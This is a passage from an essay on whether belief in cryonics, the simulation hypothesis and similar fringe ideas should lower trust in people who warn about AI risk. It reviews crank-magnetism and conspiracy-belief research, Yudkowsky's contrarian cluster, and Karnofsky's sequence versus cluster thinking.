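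Some readers will think it unfair to mark Joseph down for his religion but fair to mark Ruth down for cryonics, and others will think the reverse. There is one good reason to treat them differently. Many people absorb a religion from their parents as children, so their faith may reveal little about how they weigh evidence as adults. Almost nobody inherits a belief in cryonics, and people who take it up have usually weighed an unusual argument and accepted it. Cryonics would therefore be a better guide to someone's judgement than religion, but it could point to good judgement or bad. This reason for treating them differently would not apply if Joseph had converted as an adult after reading arguments for the existence of God.

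The blogger Topher Hallquist wrote that the LessWrong community had "crackpot tendencies" and faulted Yudkowsky for being too sure of himself about quantum mechanics, consciousness and cryonics. Scott Alexander's reply, *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, points out that Hallquist had signed up for cryonics himself. He differed only in thinking that copying a frozen brain into a computer was more likely to work than repairing it with tiny machines, a distinction most people would find comical. Hallquist had also declared Thomas Aquinas's arguments for God worthless, although they had convinced most of the best minds in Europe for centuries, and had given up on a book defending them after 20 pages.

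Alexander concedes that he finds Yudkowsky badly overconfident much of the time, so Hallquist may have been right about that, whatever his own habits. But Alexander shows that Hallquist judged Yudkowsky by a standard he didn't apply to himself. Richard Fumerton, a contributor to Feldman and Warfield's book, noticed a similar problem. He suggests that a philosopher can discount colleagues who disagree with her on the grounds that philosophers are generally unreliable about such questions, but he admits that this casts doubt on her own opinion too.

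### The correct contrarian cluster

All these difficulties come from judging people by questions that have no agreed answer. Yudkowsky proposed a way around this in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009). He guessed, without claiming to have evidence, that a person who holds one contrarian view is more likely than average to hold others. He thought some of these contrarians must disagree with the majority because they have thought harder, and that the problem is to find them.

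A single belief won't identify an unreliable thinker. Yudkowsky's example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world. One person might accept it after learning the physics and comparing the theories, and another because it would be fun if there were a world in which Jesus was Batman. The first has shown good judgement, while Yudkowsky thinks the second is more likely to believe in homeopathy.

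Yudkowsky's solution is to start with anchors, questions that divide people but whose answers are certain. A pollster would put a long list of contrarian claims to ten thousand educated people, pick out those who got the anchors right, and see what they thought of the other claims. Yudkowsky says he would look into cold fusion more seriously if this group were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in it. He says he prefers to analyse the arguments themselves, and that indirect evidence like this "should be spice, not meat".

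Yudkowsky proposed three questions as anchors for telling one contrarian from another. He thought the right answers were that God does not exist, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, and that philosophical zombies, beings physically identical to people but without consciousness, are impossible. Chalmers is the best-known defender of the view that zombies are possible. Yudkowsky rejected natural selection and the theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center as anchors because he considered them the wrong kind of controversy for this purpose.

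He also left out cryonics because he did not consider it certain enough, though he strongly favours it. The same post lists it with religion and diet as a subject on which the majority's errors matter a great deal. He ends by suggesting that people are informally using his method when they notice that many clever people give cryonics a better chance than the public does. He is judging cryonics by the people who believe in it. The critics instead judge those people by their belief, which treats cryonics as an anchor to which the right answer is no. If cryonics is too uncertain to be evidence of good thinking, the critics can't use it as evidence of bad thinking either.

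### Whether the anchors hold

Many-worlds is a minority view among physicists. In a 2025 survey by the journal Nature, about 15 per cent of the more than 1,100 physicists who replied favoured it, while 36 per cent favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional textbook account. These figures don't show that many-worlds is false, and some distinguished physicists are as sure of it as Yudkowsky is. Alexander's reply quotes David Deutsch of Oxford, who compares his colleagues' reluctance to accept it with Galileo refusing to believe that the Earth goes round the Sun. But an outsider who can't do the physics has little reason to treat a minority opinion among specialists as settled. If he thinks many-worlds is probably false, he will see people who are sure of it as the wrong sort of contrarian.

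The zombie question fails for a different reason. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 24 per cent leaned towards thinking that zombies are possible, 37 per cent thought they were conceivable but impossible, and 16 per cent thought they were not even conceivable. Yudkowsky rejects zombies, as did 53 per cent of those polled, so giving his answer hardly marks a philosopher out as a contrarian. But the 24 per cent who disagree are far too many for an anchor that he thought "as reliable as it gets".

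Yudkowsky admitted that his three anchors had more in common with one another than with a subject like nutrition, so a person could get them all right and still be a poor judge of diets. Adding other kinds of question would help, but each one is another chance for the pollster to be wrong. If a pollster is 90 per cent sure of each of three anchors, and they are independent, the chance that all three are right is 73 per cent. Adding a fourth that is only 80 per cent certain lowers it to 58 per cent.

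A commenter objected that somebody who can't follow the mathematics should not be certain about many-worlds. Yudkowsky replied that the anchors have to be true but need not be easy, and that it is up to the people polled to work them out or find the right physicists to trust. That is correct, but the person who draws up the list can only use his own judgement to decide which answers are true. Like Ann, he then marks others by their answers to disputed questions on which he assumes he is right, so those who agree with him score best.

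Another reader objected that the post encouraged people to show agreement with Yudkowsky by giving his answers, which would weaken the test. The reply in the thread was that nobody would use these questions to poll LessWrong's own readers, because Yudkowsky had been teaching them the answers for years. If those who passed were also unusually worried about AI, the most likely explanation would be that they had read him.

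Yudkowsky's idea would work better if pollsters didn't have to vouch for the answers to its anchor questions. In one version, he imagines calling a thousand economists, asking whether they believe in many-worlds, and comparing the believers' predictions for the economy with everyone else's. A pollster who kept the answers and waited a few years could see which group had predicted better without knowing whether many-worlds is true. The pollster could also ask the same economists about cryonics.

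## Whether fringe beliefs go together and predict other errors

The critics' third premise is that people who make mistakes like these are more likely than others to make mistakes elsewhere. The poll of economists that Yudkowsky imagined would test this directly, but nobody seems to have run it. Psychologists have instead measured how often people who hold one fringe belief also hold others, which is easier to study. Bloggers who write about pseudoscience call this pattern "crank magnetism".

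### Crank magnetism

The tendency of people who hold one fringe belief to hold others is called crank magnetism. The term seems to have first appeared online in June 2007, as the title of an article by Mark and Chris Hoofnagle, according to McGill Office for Science and Society's *Crank Magnetism at the Weston A. Price Foundation* (2024). David Gorski, a surgeon who blogs as Orac, says in Respectful Insolence's *The “vindication of all kooks” corollary to the principle of crank magnetism* (2009) that cranks don't mind crankery in each other because they all see themselves as brave opponents of orthodoxy. His examples include a doctor who combined alternative medicine with Holocaust denial, and a neurosurgeon who rejects both evolution and climate science.

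Gorski also describes how, after hackers released climate scientists' emails in 2009, creationists and people who deny that HIV causes AIDS mistakenly treated the emails as support for their own theories. He compares this to the courtroom maxim "false in one thing, false in all things", which he thinks makes sense for a witness but not for a scientific theory with several independent lines of evidence behind it. Likewise, critics can reasonably cite cryonics against the AI warnings only to question the credibility of the people giving them.

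Writers differ on why fringe beliefs cluster. The NESS's *New California Initiative* (2018), a post on a sceptics' blog, attributes it to method, since people who reason badly will keep getting bad results. If so, the fault should also affect what they think about AI. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *More on crank magnetism*, thinks that committing to one fringe theory makes it easier to commit to another. Once somebody has moved from keeping an open mind about a theory to believing it, and to believing that powerful people are suppressing it, the next such step is easier. The blogger Mark Palko suggests that conspiracy theorists also tolerate one another's theories in return for the same courtesy.

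Gelman's and Palko's explanations don't fit the typical LessWrong reader well. Someone who gives cryonics a 10 per cent chance of working has not taken Gelman's decisive step, and Palko's pact would be hard to keep on a forum whose own readers complain about its interest in cryonics. Ruth, who expects doctors to revive the dead, is closer to what Gelman has in mind, although she doesn't claim anyone is suppressing the truth.

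Gordin (2020), a historian of science at Princeton, observes that most devotees of one fringe theory hold others, and that the content of the beliefs often explains the combination. Hot Air's *Fringe theories stack* (2022) reprints the passage. Anyone who thinks the Earth is flat, for example, has to think that NASA faked its photographs of a round one. In the nineteenth century, spiritualism, the attempt to contact the dead at séances, went with socialism, vegetarianism and votes for women, because all of them promised to free the oppressed. Like Orwell's list of cranks, this list includes a cause that nearly everybody now supports, in this case votes for women.

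### Conspiracies, ghosts and rejected science

Psychologists usually report how closely two beliefs go together as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no link. Suppose one person in five believes in ghosts and one in five believes the moon landings were fake. If the correlation is 0.5, 60 per cent of people who hold one belief also hold the other, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. If it is 0.16, the figures are 33 and 17 per cent.

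The sociologist Ted Goertzel surveyed residents of New Jersey and reported in 1994 that people who believed one conspiracy theory were more likely to believe others. He thought some people have a "monological" belief system, in which each conspiracy serves as evidence for the next. *Connecting the dots* reports that later studies have commonly found the same result, even for unrelated theories.

People who believe in conspiracies also tend to believe in the paranormal. *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, a study of 723 people, reports that paranormal belief had a correlation of 0.55 with conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to suspect hidden plots, and 0.47 with belief in conspiracies about COVID-19. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, Bruder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46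 between conspiracy mentality and paranormal belief among about 120 people. The correlation was 0.48 for belief in psychic powers but only 0.17 for ordinary superstition, which was too weak to be sure of. But *Why conspiracy theorists are not always paranoid* mentions another study, of 120 students, that found no link between conspiracy mentality and paranormal belief.

Conspiracy thinking also goes with rejecting science. *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* compared it with belief in free markets. Support for free markets strongly predicted rejection of climate science, whose findings could lead to regulation, but had little to do with attitudes to vaccines and nothing to do with attitudes to genetically modified food. Conspiracy thinking predicted rejection of all the scientific claims, though more strongly for some than others. The researchers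 left conspiracy theories about subjects such as climate change out of this analysis, so none of those they counted was directly about the scientific claims. This is some of the best evidence for the critics, because it suggests a habit of mind that affects unrelated subjects.

Stasielowicz (2022) pooled 686 correlations from 127 samples and found that believers in pseudoscience are more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Ernst (2024), who writes about alternative medicine, agreed after reading the comments on his blog. His impression may be right, but he was most likely to notice the believers who argue with sceptics online.

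A larger analysis, *The conspiratorial mind* (2023), covered 170 studies and 158,473 participants. People who believed in conspiracies scored somewhat lower on intelligence tests, with an average correlation of −0.16. They also scored lower on open-minded thinking (−0.25), reported more unusual experiences (0.35) and were more likely to see the world as a dangerous place (0.39). A critic might hold that last result against people who warn of catastrophe, but seeing danger is a mistake only if the danger isn't real. Shauna Bowes, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (*Why do people believe in conspiracy theories?*) that about 90 per cent of the 52 variables they examined were significantly related to conspiracy belief, so a link between a trait and conspiracy belief means little unless it is strong.

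### What the questionnaires leave out

Most questionnaires ask people to rate each claim on a scale instead of saying whether they believe it. If 80 people out of 100 rate two conspiracy theories 1 out of 7, for "certainly false", and the other 20 rate both 3, for "probably false", the ratings correlate perfectly although nobody believes either theory. Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton reported in 2012 that the higher people rated the claim that Princess Diana faked her death, the higher they rated the claim that she was murdered. This correlation would also appear if some people thought both stories were slightly possible and others dismissed both, so it doesn't show that conspiracy theorists believe two contradictory things, as many readers concluded.

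The same problem would affect any study of LessWrong's readers. Someone who gives cryonics a 10 per cent chance of working and the simulation hypothesis a 15 per cent chance of being true would look like a believer in both compared with someone who gives each 0.1 per cent. A correlation between those answers might only mean that some people are slower than others to rule things out.

Researchers also choose which beliefs to ask about. *Correlations Among High School Students' Beliefs about Conspiracy, Authoritarianism, and Scientific Literacy* explains that Lobato and colleagues (2014) grouped paranormal, conspiracy and pseudoscientific beliefs as "epistemically unwarranted" because they fall short of the totality of the evidence. In *Urban Legends and Paranormal Beliefs*, Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues (2017) describe a similar category of "anomalous" beliefs, which contradict orthodox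 scientific understanding of the world, and test the idea on 222 volunteers. These categories are reasonable for studying error, but a questionnaire that contains only mistaken odd ideas will make everyone who accepts odd ideas look mistaken. It can't show how an open-minded person would do on a mixture of true and false odd ideas. Yudkowsky's guess that contrarian views go together allows for contrarians who are right, but these studies can't identify them.

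Beliefs grouped in one category can also relate differently to other beliefs. *The usual suspects* divided spirituality into parts and found that a sense of unity with nature correlated with conspiracy beliefs, at above 0.38, while a sense of connection to other people did not. *The ambivalent role of spirituality in explaining conspiracy belief and protest intentions* reports that Rizeq and colleagues treat conspiracy belief, paranormal belief and distrust of science as three parts of one "contaminated mindware", or stock of bad ideas. But it also cites a pandemic study in which distrust of science was directly linked to rejecting public health measures, while superstition was linked to it only indirectly, through belief in COVID-19 conspiracies. *Conspiracy thinking and the long historical shadow of Romanticism on authoritarian politics* raises the possibility that the correlations among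 such beliefs are due to unclear concepts.

In *Reasons to believe*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025) analysed 971 results on the motives for conspiracy belief and found that the choice of questionnaire also affects the size of the result. The links between motives and belief were weaker in experiments than in surveys, so the survey results may partly reflect other differences between the people who answer them.

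Even where beliefs cluster, many people hold only one or two. In a survey that The NESS cites, 49 per cent of respondents believed at least one medical conspiracy theory and 18 per cent believed three or more, so most believers held only one or two. Distrusting everyone with at least one such belief would mean distrusting about half the public.

### Whether the findings apply to programmers and philosophers

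Questionnaires on fringe beliefs usually cover ghosts, psychic powers, witchcraft and conspiracies, and no published study seems to have added cryonics or the simulation hypothesis. The LessWrong surveys come closest. They found that cryonics sign-ups and worry about AI both become more common with greater involvement in the forum. This links a side belief to the claim being judged, but it isn't evidence about errors on other subjects.

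The surveys also give a reason to doubt that LessWrong readers resemble the believers psychologists study. In 2024 the median respondent put the probability of anything supernatural at 0.1 per cent. If one general weakness led people to believe in ghosts, conspiracies and cryonics, we would expect readers who take cryonics seriously to be more inclined to believe in ghosts too. Most of them are not, although a minority gave much higher probabilities and may fit the pattern.

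Education is another difference, since most of the advocates are well educated. *Thinking false and slow* found that people who endorsed implausible claims had less education than those who did not, and in the study of 723 people, conspiracy and paranormal beliefs were both less common among the better educated. But education explains little of the link between the two kinds of belief. Controlling for education with that study's figures lowers the correlation only from 0.55 to about 0.52, so people with the same schooling would still tend to accept or reject both kinds together.

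Actively open-minded thinking means looking for evidence against one's own opinions and changing them when it turns up. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reports that it correlated with superstitious thinking at −0.44 in a university sample and −0.59 among online workers. The link is weaker among students but still strong, so a critic can fairly say that education doesn't protect people from this fault. But the scale relies on people's reports of their own thinking. LessWrong's readers have spent years reading essays in praise of changing one's mind and would probably score well whether or not they do it.

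*Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs* describes a study in which low cognitive ability predicted paranormal and conspiracy beliefs better than anything else the researchers measured. A stranger's belief in astral projection is therefore partly evidence of lower general ability. But readers can judge Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's ability from their published work, so their side beliefs are evidence only of faults that clever people can also have, such as overconfidence.

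### What a correlation would do to trust in Ruth

Ruth's listener assumed that a belief in cryonics was four times as common among unreliable thinkers as among reliable ones, and his trust in her fell from 50 to 20 per cent. In that example, this amounts to a correlation of 0.23 between holding the belief and being unreliable. The table shows how weaker correlations would affect his trust if half of all thinkers are still unreliable and one in eight still holds the belief.

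| Correlation between the side belief and being unreliable | How many times more common the belief is among unreliable thinkers | Trust in Ruth after learning of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 0.10 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 0.16 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.23 | 4.0 | 20% |

Conspiracy belief has a correlation of 0.16 with lower intelligence and about 0.23 with less open-minded thinking. If belief in cryonics were like belief in an ordinary conspiracy theory, and if those two measures were a fair guide to reliability, the listener's invented figure would be about right or somewhat too harsh. Both conditions are doubtful. A listener who thinks the true correlation is nearer 0.05 should hardly change his opinion of Ruth.

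### Counting failed claims

A critic could ask how often people who make extraordinary claims turn out to be right, instead of relying on questionnaires. Tallies exist for a few kinds of claim.

One count comes from a web page where the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger listed claimed answers to P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The page eventually listed more than a hundred. Some claimed to prove that the answer is yes and others that it is no, so a large share had to be wrong whatever the truth is, and specialists have accepted none of them. The other count comes from the magician James Randi, who offered a prize, eventually a million dollars, to anyone who could demonstrate a paranormal power in a test that both sides had agreed on beforehand. More than a thousand people applied before his foundation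 ended the challenge in 2015, and nobody won.

These counts are bleak, but they are less precise than they look. If a hundred independent attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Many of Randi's applicants were never tested. Woeginger listed only the attempts he knew of, which leaves out amateurs who never published and any professionals who found the gap in their proof before announcing a result. Physicists receive similar manuscripts. The American Institute of Physics holds a collection of crank theories sent to Alex Harvey, a physicist at Queens College in New York, and AIP's *Was Einstein Wrong?* draws on it. The collection includes only what people chose to send him.

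The people on Woeginger's list say they have settled a precise question that has defeated the experts. Randi's applicants claim a power that contradicts well-tested physics and that a simple experiment could confirm in an afternoon. Somebody who says she has shown that human extinction is practically certain resembles the people on Woeginger's list, because she claims to have closed a question that most specialists think is open. So does somebody who claims to have proved that superintelligence is impossible, and so do the physicists who announced in 2025 that mathematics rules out the simulation hypothesis.

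The weaker claim, that AI poses a serious risk, resembles neither group. It contradicts no established result, and nobody can test it quickly. Its supporters include Hinton and Russell, who are among the most distinguished experts in the field, whereas the people on Woeginger's list were trying to convince experts who disagreed with them. But AI experts have no special training in predicting a technology's effects on the world, and many confident forecasts of disaster have failed. A critic could reasonably group the AI warnings with other forecasts of disaster, but the failure rate of P versus NP proofs is not evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

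There is also no general failure rate for fringe ideas to use instead. Gordin (2021) argues in *On the Fringe* that the doctrines people have called pseudosciences, from astrology and alchemy to creationism and parapsychology, do not have enough in common to form a single kind. Even within a narrow class, a very high failure rate justifies a low prior but not ignoring everyone. Amateurs sent in hundreds of false proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem after a German industrialist left money for a prize in 1908. Andrew Wiles, who eventually won it, was a Princeton professor whose proof other specialists could check.

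### Newton, Pauling and Mullis

Defenders of eccentric thinkers usually cite great scientists who held strange beliefs. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy and on calculating dates from biblical prophecy. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, attended séances and campaigned against smallpox vaccination. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, though trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS. Lynn Margulis established that some structures inside our cells descend from free-living bacteria. She also doubted that HIV causes AIDS and rejected the official account of the September 11 attacks.

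This list cannot show how often people with fringe beliefs do good work, because it includes only people who did. Suppose 10,000 scientists hold some fringe belief and one in 1,000 of them makes a great discovery, while another 100,000 hold none and one in 100 of them does. The believers are then a tenth as likely to succeed, yet someone could still list ten who made great discoveries. To learn the rate, someone would have to count the failures too, or compare how common such beliefs are among prizewinners and among ordinary scientists in the same fields.

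The list does refute the strongest version of the critics' premise, that someone who is badly wrong about one thing can't be trusted about anything. A chemist who dismissed Pauling's work on the chemical bond because of his views on vitamin C would have lost far more than she gained. The crank magnetism idea has similar exceptions. *A Common Thread Runs Through Crankery?* (Kloor, 2011) quotes a reader who pointed out that Randi, a prominent critic of psychics, had questioned global warming, while Prince Charles, a champion of alternative medicine, was among the most vocal supporters of climate science.

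Some of these cases are weaker evidence than they sound. Alchemy was a respectable subject in Newton's day, and Gordin notes that some pseudosciences began as sciences. Margulis's theory of the cell was an outlier at first, and Gradowski (2024) argues in *Fringe Theories* that many theories now in the mainstream began the same way. Wallace, Pauling and Mullis did their best-known work before they took up their fringe beliefs, so their cases may show that judgement can decline with age or fame.

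These scientists were mostly right about subjects they had worked on for years and in which colleagues could correct them, and mostly wrong about subjects where neither was true. This pattern favors some of the people who warn about AI more than others. A researcher who has spent her career building AI systems and also hopes that cryonics will work is in much the same position as Pauling, and her odd belief about cryonics is little evidence against her grasp of machine learning. But when she predicts how governments, companies and machines will behave in 20 years, she is outside the subject in which others have tested her. The comparison with Pauling gives no reason to trust a writer who has never worked in an area where mistakes come to light quickly, or to trust a chip executive's or software engineer's assurance that everything will be fine.

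Psychologists have shown that people who accept one claim of a certain kind tend to accept others of the same kind. But they have not asked very knowledgeable people about cryonics and simulation theory and then scored their predictions on unrelated questions whose answers nobody yet knew. The third premise therefore depends on how much error on one subject predicts error on another among such people, which nobody has measured.

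## Shared premises, shared habits and double counting

Ruth's listener has cut his trust in her from 50 to 20 per cent because she believes in cryonics. Suppose he now learns that she also thinks we live in a simulation. By the critics' fourth premise, he should trust her even less and expect the weakness he has found to affect what she says about AI. Whether that is right depends on why the same people tend to hold both beliefs. The beliefs may rest on the same assumptions or come from the same way of thinking, or people may have picked both up from the same friends.

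### A second odd belief

Suppose that, as with cryonics, 20 per cent of unreliable thinkers and 5 per cent of reliable ones believe we are simulated. If the two beliefs are otherwise unconnected, the listener should divide the odds that Ruth is reliable by four again, from 1:4 to 1:16. His trust in her falls to about 6 per cent, and the probability he gives to an AI catastrophe falls from 4.6 to 2.7 per cent, not far above the 2 per cent he started with.

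But suppose everyone who believes in cryonics also believes in simulation theory, because one idea leads to the other. Then he learned nothing new when he heard about the second belief, so his trust should stay at 20 per cent and his probability at 4.6 per cent.

Most real pairs of beliefs fall between these cases. The listener needs to know how common the second belief is among reliable people who hold the first, and how common it is among unreliable people who hold the first.

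| Who believes in the simulation, among people who believe in cryonics | Trust in Ruth | Probability of the AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the unreliable, 5% of the reliable | 6% | 2.7% |
| 60% of the unreliable, 40% of the reliable | 14% | 3.8% |
| Everyone | 20% | 4.6% |
| 60% of the unreliable, 90% of the reliable | 27% | 5.8% |

In the last row, a second odd belief makes Ruth more credible. That could happen if the simulation hypothesis followed from something believers in cryonics accept, and careful thinkers were quicker to notice the connection.

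The difference grows with the length of the list. Five unconnected odd beliefs would leave the listener with 0.1 per cent trust in Ruth, while five that all followed from one would leave him with 20 per cent. A critic who lists many strange beliefs to discredit someone is assuming, usually without saying so, that the beliefs are unconnected.

### What each belief assumes

Cryonics, the simulation hypothesis and the fear of AI share some assumptions, but fewer than one might expect. Cryonics has two columns in the table because advocates disagree about whether future doctors would repair a frozen brain or copy it into a computer.

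| Assumption | Cryonics by repair | Cryonics by copying | We live in a simulation | AI could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preserved brain still holds the person's memories | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A computer could be conscious | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A copy of a person would be that person | No | Yes | No | No |
| Technology will become vastly more powerful | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some versions |
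| We have no evidence that we are not simulated | No | No | Yes | No |
| Machines could outdo people at tasks that matter | No | No | No | Yes |
| People could lose control of such machines | No | No | No | Yes |

The simulation hypothesis depends on computers being able to produce consciousness, because we have experiences and couldn't be simulated people if simulated people had none. The warning about AI depends only on what computers can do. A chess program can win whether or not it feels anything, and a machine that designed a deadly virus would do the same harm either way. Someone who is sure that only living brains can be conscious should reject the simulation hypothesis, but that belief gives them no reason to stop worrying about AI.

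This affects how much Ruth's belief in the simulation should count. She expects doctors to revive the dead, which doesn't require a conscious computer, so believing in the simulation adds an assumption. Hallquist, the blogger who criticised Yudkowsky's crackpot tendencies, thought the more likely way to be revived was as a computer copy of his brain. If he also believed in the simulation, both beliefs would depend on conscious computers. A listener who thinks computers can't be conscious should then count only one mistake against him, and the warnings about AI don't depend on it.

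Confidence in future technology is the assumption that comes closest to linking all the beliefs. If Ruth expects too much of technology in general, she may expect too much of AI as well. But the listener can examine that assumption directly, because there is a good deal of evidence about how fast AI is improving, and her opinion of cryonics adds little to it.

People who take several of these ideas seriously don't always accept all of them. In *Fourteen Wild Ideas*, Hanson (2001) listed cryonics, copying minds into computers, living in a simulation and the many-worlds interpretation, among others, and guessed that at least a third of the list was likely true. The list includes both "No Aliens" and "Aliens Came & Left", which would be hard to believe together. A critic who counted all fourteen ideas against Hanson would be including several that Hanson may well have thought false.

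### Cegłowski's basket

A person can accept all six premises in Cegłowski's account of Bostrom's argument without assuming that artificial life can be sentient, even though Cegłowski claims that anyone persuaded by AI risk has to accept a whole basket of other beliefs. He sets out the premises on Idle Words and says they lead to disaster. Three of them concern cleverer minds, faster computers and self-improvement. The others are that thinking minds exist, that the brain is ordinary matter whose workings electronics could in principle copy, and that an artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics. None of the six mentions consciousness. Cegłowski brings it in only when he gets to the simulation hypothesis, where he begins by supposing that "sentient artificial life is possible".

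He also says that most people find it easy to accept the premise that the brain is ordinary matter. So he shares one of the assumptions that make the strange beliefs possible, and doesn't think holding it is a sign of bad judgement.

Most of the other beliefs in the basket are about what a superintelligent machine could do if it were friendly. Cegłowski himself says that a "kind" AI could raise the dead and that a friendly one would bring immortality. Someone who expects the machine to kill everyone doesn't expect to live forever. Fearing that a future system will help terrorists make a virus doesn't require any opinion about molecular machines or the galaxy.

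Cegłowski is closer to the truth about the most extreme warnings. Someone who thinks a machine could wipe out humanity with technology nobody has yet imagined must think it extraordinarily powerful, and would have trouble denying that a machine with better aims could cure ageing. But the miracles in the basket then all come from one belief about how powerful the machine would be. The four separate routes to immortality he lists make believers sound four times as credulous, but three of them rest mainly on that belief, and only the fourth, the simulator's backup, also needs the simulation hypothesis.

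### Following an argument to a strange conclusion

The critics have a better case if a habit of mind links these beliefs. Someone who accepts a strange conclusion whenever she can't find a flaw in the argument will sooner or later accept a false one, and nothing limits the habit to cryonics. Suppose the unreliable thinkers who believe in cryonics are mostly people who fall for clever arguments, and that they therefore warn of an AI catastrophe 40 per cent of the time instead of 10. As in the worked example, the probability of the claim then falls to 2.7 per cent, the same as if the listener had discovered a second, unconnected odd belief.

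Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) describes being too easily persuaded. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they would accept a valid argument's conclusion even if they disliked it. The friend said the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to LessWrong, existed in large part to find or create such people. Alexander agreed, but a few hours later decided it would be a terrible idea.

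When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and found it so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for replies. Then he read the replies and found them just as obviously correct, and then the replies to those. He escaped this cycle by reading other crackpots, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted each other. Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should take the professors' word for it. He thinks most people should treat most strange arguments the same way.

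Alexander thinks clever people may be in more danger than others, because they have rarely lost an argument badly enough to learn this caution. He suggests this may be why so many terrorists are engineers, though he supports the idea only with a half-remembered study and speculation. If he is right, the intelligence of the people who warn about AI gives little reassurance that their warnings are sound. Cegłowski took his remedy from this essay, so one of the critics' best arguments comes from a rationalist.

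Alexander said he had never heard a coherent argument against Bostrom's simulation argument, but had also never met anyone who fully accepted it and lived accordingly. Even the cleverest people he knew set it aside. This counts in the rationalists' favour, because someone who gives the hypothesis a 15 per cent chance and carries on as before has not followed the argument to the end. The belief is therefore weak evidence that they habitually follow arguments that far. Signing up for cryonics is stronger evidence, since it costs money every month.

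Readers of the essay disagreed about whether ordinary people can check strange claims for themselves. One had been confused about strong AI (machines with general intelligence like ours), and had read papers and textbooks and asked friends who did AI research until she was fairly sure of her opinion. She thought this was not especially hard. Another replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as sensible and confident and thought global warming was a hoax. Feeling that one has checked a claim properly is therefore not enough, and neither reader could tell people who had done so from people who only felt they had, except by already knowing the right answer.

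Distrust of clever arguments also fails when the respectable opinion is the bad one. When Alexander reposted *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* on Slate Star Codex in 2019, a law student commented that nearly everyone involved in the history of compulsory sterilisation in America had very convincing arguments for it. Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic, was the only justice to dissent when the Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Buck v. Bell*. He gave no reasons, so we don't know whether his religion influenced him. If it did, a belief that many of his educated contemporaries considered backward helped him see what they missed.

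### One chain or several

Holden Karnofsky described the habit more exactly in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of a decision, makes her best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several points of view and limits how much any uncertain one can count, however dramatic its conclusion. If a doubtful argument implies that helping animals does 100,000 times as much good as helping the poor, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than if the figure were ten. Karnofsky adds "regression to normality", the principle that the stranger the action an argument recommends, the firmer its support must be.

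Karnofsky's example of sequence thinking is Hanson's case for cryonics, which has ten steps, each with a probability between 50 and 80 per cent. All ten hold 11 per cent of the time if every step has an 80 per cent chance, and 0.1 per cent of the time if every step has a 50 per cent chance. If Hanson is right to give nine steps 80 per cent, but the tenth really has a chance of one in 100,000, the overall chance falls to about one in 750,000. Overlooking an unlikely step would also make his estimate too high. Karnofsky thinks that such mistakes usually make an unusual plan look better than it is.

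An argument for an AI catastrophe can have the same fault, and someone who has overlooked a step in the case for cryonics may overlook one here. The listener can allow for this by asking Ruth what would be left of her warning if any one step failed. If she claims that extinction is nearly certain, she needs every step of a long argument to hold. If she claims that the risk is serious, and supports this with experiments on existing systems, the opinions of people who build them and the record of companies losing control of their products, she can lose one reason and still have the others. Sequence thinking is therefore a much better objection to the first claim than to the second.

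Karnofsky's history gives the advocates some support, because he distrusts long chains of reasoning but came to accept effective altruists' worries about global catastrophes. He had resisted their opinions on which catastrophes were most worrying because these seemed to come from naive chains of logic. He later decided that the people who held them had researched them more thoroughly than he had supposed. However, he was already part of the same movement, so he wasn't judging these opinions as an outsider.

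Holden Karnofsky doesn't think everybody should become a cluster thinker. He thinks most of the world regresses to normality far too much, and effective altruists often do so too little. He prefers sequence thinking for finding new ideas and cluster thinking for deciding what to do. Someone who works out the odds for cryonics to see where they lead is using sequence thinking as he recommends, so critics should mainly suspect people who then stake a great deal on the answer.

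### Beliefs in watertight compartments

Some rationalists have treated the habit as a virtue. Newsome (2010), in *Taking Ideas Seriously*, praises Yudkowsky for seeing at once that the idea of a technological singularity, a sudden leap in machine intelligence, affected everything else he believed. Newsome defines taking an idea seriously as changing one's mind about it and then updating all one's other beliefs to match. His examples of ideas that deserve this treatment include threats to human survival, the singularity, molecular machines and cryonics, and he regrets having been slow to do it with the simulation argument. The post is strong evidence for the critics' view that one disposition leads to both the warnings and the odd beliefs, though Newsome has since disowned the post.

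Even so, he thought cryonics was irrational for himself, and he said explaining why people under 30 shouldn't sign up would mean discussing when the singularity would come. Presumably he meant that somebody who expects a superintelligent machine to cure death or kill everybody within her lifetime has little reason to sign up. In his case, the belief about AI was a reason against cryonics.

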